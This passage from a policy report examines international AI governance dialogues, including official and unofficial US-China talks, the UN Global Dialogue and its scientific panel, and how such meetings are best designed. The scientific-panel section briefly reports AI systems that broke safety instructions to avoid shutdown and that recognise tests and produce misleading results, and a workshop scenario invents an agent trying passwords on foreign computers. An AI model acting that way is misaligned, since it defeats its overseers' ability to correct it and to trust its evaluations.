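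Chinese officials have refused crisis calls for political reasons, not because the equipment failed. They are often unwilling to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, and they sometimes refuse a call to show anger. Some Chinese analysts add that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing. An AI channel might avoid this last objection, since neither side benefits if the other's models escape, but the first two problems would remain if it connected political leaders. A written link between technical offices would be more likely to work, because a duty officer can acknowledge a message about a runaway program without taking a position on who was to blame.

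The closest precedent for an AI channel is the regular ministerial talks on cybercrime that Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015. A hotline to support them opened the following year, but the talks lapsed during Trump's first term. An AI incident channel that depends on good relations between two presidents could easily lapse too. However, commanders on both sides did talk usefully by telephone during the South China Sea scare of 2020.

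### Promises, and what can be seen to work

The official talks do much better if one counts announcements than if one counts things that are known to operate.

| Outcome | Announced | Known to operate or to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Exchanges on risks and benefits, and on testing according to the American side | Two rounds of talks, with little published about what either side learned |
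| Change of belief | Nothing | Not measured |
| Joint text | Matching sentences on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on the dialogue in 2026 | No single document signed by both governments |
| Commitment by a named party | Human control over nuclear use and an incident channel, according to both; human involvement in military AI, according to Bessent | Nobody outside can check the nuclear promise, and the military one has no agreed public wording |
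| Changed conduct | A working channel, with no opening date | No public evidence |

The promises still have some value because two rival governments have said publicly that AI accidents could cause a crisis between them, which unofficial dialogues could not say on their behalf. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw its working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders. That would be a considerable improvement on 2024, when one meeting led to nothing further. The effort's success depends on officials whose names and duties have not been announced.

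The governments could fairly easily let outsiders judge the channel. Each could name the office responsible and confirm that the two offices exchange test messages, as the Cold War operators did, without revealing any threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before their trade arrangement expires.

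## The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting, open to all 193 member states and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. It is the closest thing so far to the worldwide forum that the Chinese government says it wants. A separate panel of 40 experts supplies evidence for the meeting. At the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, delegates explained their priorities but negotiated no text and made no joint commitment.

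### Evidence in one body, politics in another

Governments agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted in September 2024. Settling the terms took until August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted them without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Both bodies must keep to non-military AI, so they cannot address the American and Chinese promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

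The panel reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. After an open call, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel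 Peace Prize.

Scientists and diplomats are kept apart because of a dilemma that Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists lose credibility if governments control them, but governments may ignore scientists who have no connection with them. The climate panel deals with this by giving governments a say in both the questions and the summaries, but each of its assessments takes six or seven years, which is too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

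Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel runs and more say in who joins it. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to limit the large technology companies' involvement, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

Because of the separation, delegates cannot delete findings they dislike, but they also do not have to respond to them. A government that has approved a climate summary finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards, whereas no government has approved the AI panel's work.

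### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations.

Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because it would leave only 52 with previous experience. Only about 30 states missed the Geneva meeting, so at least 56 or so of the 86 countries that had signed the New Delhi Declaration in February must have attended. He may have been counting a narrower set of talks. Many of the delegations were certainly new to the subject, and several people at a later Brookings discussion called the meeting the first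 real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance.

The sessions covered four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its wider effects on society
- the divide between countries that have AI and countries that lack it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how to make different countries' rules compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The American government sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to "the absence of the United States". That is too strong, though the American delegation was junior for a country with most of the leading AI companies.

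Afterwards the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They said that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and that nobody can govern AI alone. The first three points match three of the themes, but the fourth is a general point about cooperation instead of the theme of safe AI, which suggests that delegates found safety the hardest subject to agree on.

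Companies and civil society groups attended alongside the ministers but had few chances to talk with them directly, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote. The coalitions wanted the summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, but the four areas of convergence include no such list.

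### Capacity first or safety first

In the six months before the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI.

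The evidence for a clash between states that want AI and citizens who fear it is weaker than it looks. The ranking probably comes from the consultation form, which appears in a submission by the GSA (2026), a coalition of civil society groups. The form asked each respondent to pick up to four priorities from the seven areas in the Assembly's resolution, so nobody had to choose between capacity and safety. If 90 out of 100 governments had ticked capacity and 85 had ticked safety, capacity would have come first even though at least 75 had ticked both. Brookings gives the order of the priorities but not the size of the gaps between them.

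The form also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", and a health ministry in a poor country can start training its staff now but can do very little about the safety of a model built in California. Governments, unlike campaigners and academics, would also receive much of the money and equipment that capacity-building brings. Most governments also represent developing countries, each of which counts as much as the United States in such a tally. The division does not seem to be simply between rich and poor countries, since so many of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, but only a breakdown by region within each group could settle this.

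Capacity and safety also overlap. A government without its own testers has to take a developer's word that a model is safe. In a November brief on capacity-building, the scientific panel recommended no policy but pointed out the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models often perform worse and can be less safe in them. Funding such tests would serve both priorities, while funding a data centre would serve only capacity. Aneja and Gupta also object that the UN's work on technology assumes throughout that more access to AI is always good.

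### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report, published shortly before the Geneva meeting, that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a system that can do a one-hour task would be able to do an eight-hour task after three doublings, or 12 to 21 months.

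Methods for controlling AI systems have not kept up with the systems' abilities. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results in them, which undermines the evidence a regulator would rely on. The panel warned that the gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

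Much of the report concerns harms that have already happened. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe have contributed to severe mental health crises, some of them fatal. AI-generated sexual images are spreading and mostly harm women and children. Ownership of computing power is also very uneven. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

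The panel made no policy recommendations, since the Assembly had told it not to prescribe policy. Its co-chairs also said that making them would politicise its work, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that they described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. But the panel came very close to recommending what governments had ranked first when it wrote that closing the gaps it had found requires "sustained investment in Member State capacity".

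### Doubts about the panel's independence

Two days after the presentation in Geneva, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown whom it was independent of, or how. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they had no evidence of improper influence. They mostly objected that information was missing.

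The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, but the public cannot read the declarations. The panel relies heavily on developers' tests of their own models, although it warns against doing so. Its secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to serve as the secretariat.

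Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel played down its disagreements. The Assembly wanted an account of the evidence, and the panel says its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Yet the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. The panel could clearly have done better, since Bengio's other project, the International AI Safety Report, does show such disagreements.

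Their other main complaint, that the panel stresses catastrophic risk because some prominent members study it, is less convincing. Much of the report covers present harms and inequality, and only a few of the panel's 40 members are safety specialists, so the rest could have outvoted them. But outsiders can't check how much influence the specialists had, because the panel has not explained how it chose its topics.

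The panel does not appear to have replied in public. Its report states that members represent no government or organisation and that the panel had full discretion over the content. This partly answers whether governments can edit its findings, but not the questions about money and interests. Publishing the members' declarations would answer some of those questions and would take almost no effort.

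### Two rival groupings

While the UN prepared its forum, China and the United States each gathered partners. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains. The comparison below draws on Brookings and includes doubts that participants raised at its July 2026 discussion.

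| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 signatories, none of them Western and few African | 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan |
| Purpose | Helping countries build their own AI capability | Securing supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths |
| Benefits | Technical cooperation, with a headquarters planned in Shanghai | Grants of $1 million to $50 million, and faster customs clearance for chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama |
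| Doubts | Largely for show, with no clear commitments | No public plan, and little money for its ambitions |

So far neither grouping gives its members much they could not get without joining. China has spread AI abroad mainly by releasing models that anyone can download, whether or not their government has signed anything. Many Pax Silica members want a promise of continued access to the best American models. They have reason to worry, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The Pax Silica declaration does not prevent the US government from doing so again.

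Neither grouping stops its members from attending the Dialogue, and all three cover different enough subjects that they could coexist. China voted for the UN panel while building its own organisation, and the EU joined Pax Silica ten days before telling delegates in Geneva that the world needed an independent scientific baseline.

Still, the two groupings probably do weaken the common forum, though not by writing competing safety rules. Most governments' first priority is building AI capacity, and the UN has no chips or models to give them. A minister with a small staff will eventually pay more attention to the meeting that might bring a data centre, and will be slow to criticise the country offering it. A state can also play the two powers off against each other, which helps that state but not the forum. At the June summit in Washington, 35 countries endorsed a "pro-growth" approach to AI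 in a joint statement. If they come to the next Dialogue committed to that position, there will be less to discuss. Some participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two groupings together would make AI governance look like a choice between Washington and Beijing.

### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot manage this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it ready within a year.

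The list combines two priorities that had seemed opposed in the consultation. Others at the summit also combined them. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted small states to buy a foreign company's AI only if the states could cut it off in an emergency. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. President Macron said by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, up from six governments at its launch. He also said that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

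A year is very little time to agree on a risk framework. Governments took eleven months to settle how a panel and a two-day meeting should work, and according to Oweke they managed it only by leaving the text vague. A risk framework would be much harder to negotiate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the idea or drop it. American opposition to global governance is another obstacle, since a framework without the United States would not cover most of the companies that build the strongest models.

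### What New York could add

By the five outcomes, the Dialogue has achieved less than the smaller AI summits, although it has existed for a much shorter time.

| Outcome | Global Dialogue and scientific panel, to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Some: the consultation showed what each group wants, but governments and others had little direct exchange |
| Change of belief | Not measured |
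| Joint text | The founding resolution, adopted by consensus. The Geneva summary is the co-chairs' own |
| Commitment by a named party | None |
| Changed conduct | No evidence |

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the panel will present its next annual report. For the first time, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide during that session whether the Dialogue and the panel continue in their present form.

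The consultations are the obvious place to start on Guterres' framework, and Costa Rica's delegation proposed a modest version in Geneva. It said countries should agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents before the New York session, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments could do this without setting up a global regulator, and a country that later wanted stricter rules would need the same definitions.

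## Which meeting designs work

The organisers of the seven dialogues made very different choices about whom to invite, what to discuss and how much to publish. The last column of the table gives the furthest of the five outcomes each dialogue reached.

| Case | Size and participants | Secrecy | Length | Agenda | Output | Link to officials | Furthest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1957–72 | 22 scientists at first, more later | Private, under the Chatham House Rule | Three to five days, repeated for years | Nuclear arms control | Proposals to governments | Some governments briefed and debriefed delegates | Changed conduct, though historians dispute the scientists' share |
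| Rival AI researchers | 22 debaters in 2023, six authors in 2025 | Private debate, published results | Eight weeks online in 2023, a two-day workshop in 2025 | How dangerous AI is and how fast it will advance | A study and a joint essay | None | Joint text |
| Chinese and Western scientists | 19 signatories at the first meeting, 32 at the fourth | Private talks, public names | Five meetings in three years | Catastrophic risks | Five statements | Briefings for Chinese officials | Joint text |
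| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU at first, later over 100 countries | Public texts, some closed sessions | Roughly yearly | Chosen by the host | Declarations and company promises | Ministers and leaders attend | Changed conduct by companies |
| Unofficial US–China talks | Over 40 people at one 2026 round | Private | About two rounds a year since 2019 | Mostly military AI | Glossaries and testing practices | Participants brief governments | Joint text |
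| Official US–China talks | Two delegations | Private, with separate public accounts | One day in 2024, part of a trade round in 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI | Matching statements | Participants are officials | Commitment by named parties |
| UN Global Dialogue | Over 3,000 people, 163 delegations | Mostly public | Two days a year | Four broad themes | Co-chairs' summary | Governments attend | Some understanding |

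Most of the promises came from the AI summits and the official US–China talks, where participants had the authority to make them. Scientists and former officials could only make recommendations, but their small private groups wrote some of the most specific texts, such as the 22 practices for testing military AI. The largest meeting, in Geneva, ended with a summary by its two chairs. The clearest change in conduct followed the promises with deadlines that companies made in Seoul.

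Seven chosen cases cannot prove that any of these features caused the results. The table has almost as many features as cases, so some patterns will appear by chance. The features also tend to occur together: most of the small meetings were private and unofficial. Pugwash had 15 years to produce its results, while the UN Dialogue has met only once. Dialogues that collapsed early left few records, so a list of well-known cases omits many of the failures needed for a fair comparison.

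### Experiments on contact and deliberation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random who takes part in a meeting. No such experiment on diplomats seems to exist, but many have tested contact between ethnic, religious and political groups.

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice best when the two groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of the authorities. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. More contact was associated with less prejudice in 94% of the samples, and Allport's conditions were not essential. The modest correlation that Founders Pledge cites comes from this review. But only 5% of the studies were experiments. Most were surveys, in which less prejudiced people may have sought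 out more contact.

*The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reviews 27 studies, all of which assigned contact between groups at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.55). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant ended up less prejudiced than about 65% of the control group, instead of the 50% expected if contact had no effect. However, the larger studies found weaker effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Thirteen of the 27 studies used college students, and none tested interracial contact among people over 25.

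The effect looks smaller still in newer research. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) reviewed 34 experiments with 35,391 participants in total. Each experiment's main outcomes were registered before they were analysed, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Contact by itself improved attitudes and behaviour by about 0.05 standard deviations, which would put the average participant ahead of only 52% of the control group. It changed how participants treated the people they had met more than how they regarded the other group as a whole. Personal trust between American and Chinese experts may likewise not extend to the other government.

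Meetings within one camp might do harm. Paluck, Green and Green describe an experiment in northern Nigeria in which young Christian and Muslim men took 16 weeks of computer classes, some in mixed groups and others in single-religion groups. Prejudice did not change. Men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the men in single-religion classes had come to discriminate more than men who took no class.

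Structured discussion of particular policies has produced much larger changes, at least at first. In September 2019, the America in One Room experiment brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in groups of about 13 under neutral moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Participants answered confidential questionnaires before and after, and nobody asked them to reach a consensus. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

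Republicans and Democrats started the weekend at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals and ended it significantly closer on 20 of those, according to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper on the same event, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Both parties moved toward opposing the idea, and the gap between them narrowed. Republicans and Democrats also came to dislike each other less.

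Most of the change in policy views had faded ten months later. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average position on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. Compared with the control group, participants showed hardly any lasting change in policy views, although they voted differently in that year's election. An organiser who wants people's considered opinions should therefore record them before everyone goes home.

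Goodwill may last longer than opinions about policy. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) reports that, a year after a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did. The study is not among the 27 randomised experiments in the 2019 review, so the participants may have been more sympathetic from the start. One workshop could not be expected to end Sri Lanka's civil war, which continued until 2009.

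These results may not hold for officials under instruction. The voters in Dallas could change their minds and say so in confidence, but a delegate needs permission to depart from the ministry's position and may damage their career by doing so. Fishkin and colleagues note that elected politicians also have little opportunity to judge arguments on their merits, because of party discipline. Many officials already know the subject well, so a balanced briefing will teach them less than it taught the voters. A delegate who does change their mind still has to persuade people at home who did not attend.

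For these reasons, the effect sizes are a poor guide to diplomacy. The methods used in Dallas may be more useful, because confidential answers and neutral moderators protect people from pressure by their own side, and delegates face more of that pressure than voters do.

### Size, secrecy and frequency

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives detailed advice on these choices, mainly for unofficial meetings of technical experts from China, the United States and elsewhere. Guest, Aird and Heide drew on the history of Pugwash, handbooks for unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement, and they admit to limited experience of such dialogues. They also warn that parts of their advice would not suit governments, which choose their own delegates and usually come to negotiate.

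Small meetings give each participant more time to speak. In a 90-minute session, 12 people can each speak for seven and a half minutes, while 163 delegations would get 33 seconds each. But a small group may overlook problems that matter elsewhere, and countries that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to follow it. A small group is probably better for drafting, as long as it then sends the draft to those who were not there.

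Guest and colleagues recommend including people from other countries even when the main aim is to help China and the United States. This makes the meeting look less like a contest between two sides and gives participants some protection against the charge of dealing with an adversary. However, of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, only India is neither one of the two rivals nor a clear American ally, so the Chinese participants may feel outnumbered if organisers choose guests purely for their expertise. When a large group gets stuck, the organisers can hand the question to a few people with something in common, such as engineers who do the same job in different countries.

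Private sessions let people test ideas and keep a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to account. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to draft safety rules for combining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had made the results more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss them as the work of a secretive group. Health authorities in the United States and elsewhere adopted the recommendations.

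Organisers can keep the talks private and publish a summary afterwards. Guest and colleagues are less sure about publishing the list of participants. Attending can harm a career, and President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared political attacks. But a statement from unnamed experts carries little weight. As a compromise, they suggest naming only the participants who benefit from being named and saying openly that the list is incomplete.

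A single meeting is cheap and may be enough to compare definitions. But there are good reasons to meet more than once. Opinions faded after Dallas, and much of the persuading in Pugwash happened at smaller follow-up meetings. Inviting the same people each time builds trust but creates few new contacts. Velasco and colleagues recommend holding the AI summit yearly, with smaller meetings of ministers and specialists in between. These meetings could check whether governments and companies had kept their earlier promises, which the Paris summit did not do.

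### Agenda, text and chair

A narrow agenda gives participants time to get beyond general statements. Velasco and colleagues partly credit a clearly defined scope for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, whoever defines the subject also decides whose problems are discussed. A meeting confined to loss of control over AI would offer little to a government whose main worry is access to the technology. An open agenda is better for a first meeting, when neither side knows what the other fears. Once both have explained their fears, they can choose one problem and stay with it.

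A text that everyone signs shows governments what rivals can accept. But participants may hide their doubts to get it finished, and the last person to object can weaken every sentence. The organisers in Dallas avoided this pressure by not seeking a consensus, and the International AI Safety Report deals with it by setting out competing views. A single document can list the agreed points first, then each disputed point with the reasons on either side. This is less impressive to announce, but the next meeting can start from it.

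Guest and colleagues want participants to work together to find out what is true instead of bargaining. A facilitator can help by supplying research findings and pointing out when people are using the same word differently. Sometimes a facilitator's most useful remark is about the meeting itself. Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of unofficial talks, once noticed that each side saw its own politics as messy but the other side's as orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to act first, and pointing this out broke the deadlock.

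A host government can attract ministers and put its own officials to work on the results, which few independent facilitators can do. But it also has interests in the outcome, and the AI summits changed direction with each new host. A government could send the invitations and pay for the venue but leave an independent facilitator to chair the sessions. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland as locations because both have fairly good relations with China and the United States. They also recommend funders with no strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on either country.

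### Topics that rivals can discuss safely

A badly run dialogue could make AI more dangerous. According to Guest and colleagues, some people who hear about catastrophic risks come away mainly impressed by how powerful AI could be, and want their own side to build it faster. To prevent this, they suggest spending little time on military uses, because discussing them encourages people to think in terms of winning and losing. This advice is reasonable for a meeting about accidents, but it would rule out most of the Brookings–Tsinghua agenda.

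Participants might also give away secrets. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. "Proliferation" is spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is revealing how advanced a country's or company's systems are when its government wanted to keep this secret. A rival might then find a weakness to attack, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess how advanced those systems are.

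The line between safe and risky often runs through the middle of a subject, as these examples from Guest and Williams illustrate.

| Subject | Fairly safe | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How to organise outside audits and tests before release | That a company has just begun testing for one particular dangerous ability |
| Regulation | Whether one national regulator works better than several | Which dangers most worry officials, if the reason is an unreleased system |
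| Safety research | Published findings, and ways to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another | Techniques for steering a model that also make it more useful |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should delay publishing a result | How a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode a system's abilities |

Even a brief remark on a riskier topic can suggest how capable a company's models are. If an engineer mentions that their company has started testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon, listeners may conclude that the model is close to being able to.

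It is less clear whether such disclosures would speed up a race between countries. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of finishing first. They think ordinary national security concerns are a better reason for caution.

Published research is the safest topic for a meeting, but also the one where a meeting adds least, because anyone can already read it. Guest and Williams accept that some discussions would be more productive if participants could mention what they had seen in unreleased systems. They leave open how much secrecy is worth giving up for safety. Governments will have to decide this, preferably before their experts attend.

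### Seats for companies

In June 2026, France invited AI executives to a working lunch with G7 leaders at their summit in Évian. Brookings calls the invitation unprecedented and says the executives came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral and several start-ups. The lunch covered regulation, networks and the infrastructure that AI needs.

There are good reasons to include executives in leaders' meetings. They know what their systems can do, can warn when a rule would not work, and can promise changes without waiting for a parliament to act. But their companies stand to gain or lose from what the leaders decide. A head of government can hardly check an executive's claim over lunch that a safeguard is too expensive, and the people most likely to challenge it, such as independent testers and smaller competitors, may not be present.

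The results in Évian were most specific on protecting children. The leaders called for measures such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Incident sharing was also on the agenda. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report on their AI practices, even though an update to it had come out in May. The companies' presence at the meeting did not ensure that leaders would build on their governments' existing scheme.

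Whether companies should have seats depends partly on the subject. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Technology companies would gain customers if it succeeded, so their interests mostly match its aim. In a discussion of compulsory safety tests, the same companies might have to argue against their own financial interests.

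It would be safer to let companies attend only some sessions. There they could present evidence for independent experts to question, and make public promises with deadlines, as they did in Seoul. Governments would then meet without them to discuss what to make compulsory.

### Two tracks for the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues want to divide the AI summits in two. A core group would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI, while a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. They call these Track 1 and Track 2, but the terms don't have their usual diplomatic meaning, since governments would take part officially in both. Their paper reappeared in January 2026, but they wrote it before the Paris summit a year earlier.

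Countries would qualify for the core group by criteria such as AI capabilities, expertise and authority over leading developers. The suggested members are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Leading AI companies would join as members or observers. Two of the paper's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably get one of those seats, though the paper states that not every author supports every recommendation.

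Core members would also choose each host from among themselves, two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, and a small permanent staff would keep records from one summit to the next. In the wider group, the host would set the agenda and could invite many more countries.

The main argument for splitting the summits is that they have been trying to do two jobs. Writing detailed rules for a few powerful systems requires a small group that meets often, whereas spreading the benefits of AI concerns nearly every country. In New Delhi, access to AI crowded out catastrophic risk, which need not happen if separate groups handle the two jobs. A small permanent staff would be valuable even without the split, because it could check whether countries had kept their earlier promises.

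The suggested membership would be hard to defend, though. The EU and five of its member states would hold six of the 16 seats, while no African or Latin American country would have one. People in the excluded countries would still suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic. The hosting rule could also exclude the neutral venues that Velasco and colleagues want. Switzerland, which will host in 2027, could not have applied because it is not on their list of core members.

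A smaller group also would not settle the dispute between China and the United States over the role of the United Nations. The proposal would probably work best for technical subjects on which both countries already want something, such as a common way to report incidents. On more ambitious subjects, the core group could deadlock just as the full summit does.

### A three-day meeting on incident reporting

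Incident reporting is a good subject for testing these ideas because the planned US–China channel and Costa Rica's proposal ahead of the UN's May 2027 session in New York both need shared rules on what to report.

Suppose 24 people meet in Singapore in March: eight from the United States, eight from China and eight from other countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya. Some are officials attending in a private capacity, ideally from the offices that would run the US–China channel. The rest are independent security experts and engineers who handle incidents at AI companies. An independent facilitator chairs the meeting, and the Chatham House Rule applies.

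A month before the meeting, the American and Chinese teams exchange their definitions of "incident", "near miss" and "loss of control". Every participant also judges, in confidence, whether each of 12 invented incidents should be reported within 24 hours, within 15 days or not at all.

| Time | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | The facilitator presents the ratings without names, and the teams explain their definitions | The four most disputed incidents |
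| Day 1, afternoon | Engineers go through two real incidents that are already public, and independent experts question them | A timeline of who knew what, and when |
| Day 1, evening | Dinner, with the teams mixed | No result required |
| Day 2, morning | Three mixed groups of eight each draft a rule for the disputed incidents | Three competing drafts |
| Day 2, afternoon | Engineers try to fill in a one-page report form, while officials compare the three drafts without them | A corrected form and one combined draft |
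| Day 3, morning | The teams exchange reports about an invented incident, in both languages and against the clock | A list of delays and misunderstandings |
| Day 3, afternoon | Participants rate the 12 incidents again in confidence, then settle the text | The form, the agreed rules and the remaining disputes |

An invented incident might involve an AI agent that misreads an instruction, tries passwords on 200 computers in another country and gets into none of them. Half of the participants might say they would report this, and half that they would not. The facilitator would then ask what each person counts as harm, and might find that one half counts attempts while the other counts only damage. A rule covering every attempt would send the duty officers too many trivial reports, but a rule covering only damage would miss an agent that nearly got into a hospital's computers.

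The groups might therefore propose reporting an attempt if the agent continued after an order to stop, or if it targeted a hospital, a power grid or a military network. If 18 of the 24 participants supported this wording on the last day, the text would include it as the majority view, with the other six participants' objections beside it.

Participants would discuss only invented incidents and ones already in the news. This would still risk disclosure, because an engineer who calls an invented incident unrealistic reveals something about what current models can do. The facilitator should therefore ask whether an incident ought to be reported, and never whether it could happen. For the same reason, the form would cover what the system did and which computers it reached, but not how its developers built it.

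The organisers would publish the text within a week and send it to the co-chairs of the New York session. In September they would ask participants to rate the 12 incidents once more, and ask both governments whether they had tried the form in a test message. If the ratings had diverged again and neither government had sent a test, the organisers should change the guest list or the topic before paying for a second meeting.

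## Why talks stall when interests are opposed

Even a well-designed meeting can fail if the parties want different outcomes. Agreed rules for reporting incidents, for example, would not settle whether the United States or China should lead in AI. In such a conflict, how much talks help depends largely on what each side would gain by breaking its word.

### Two states that restrain or race

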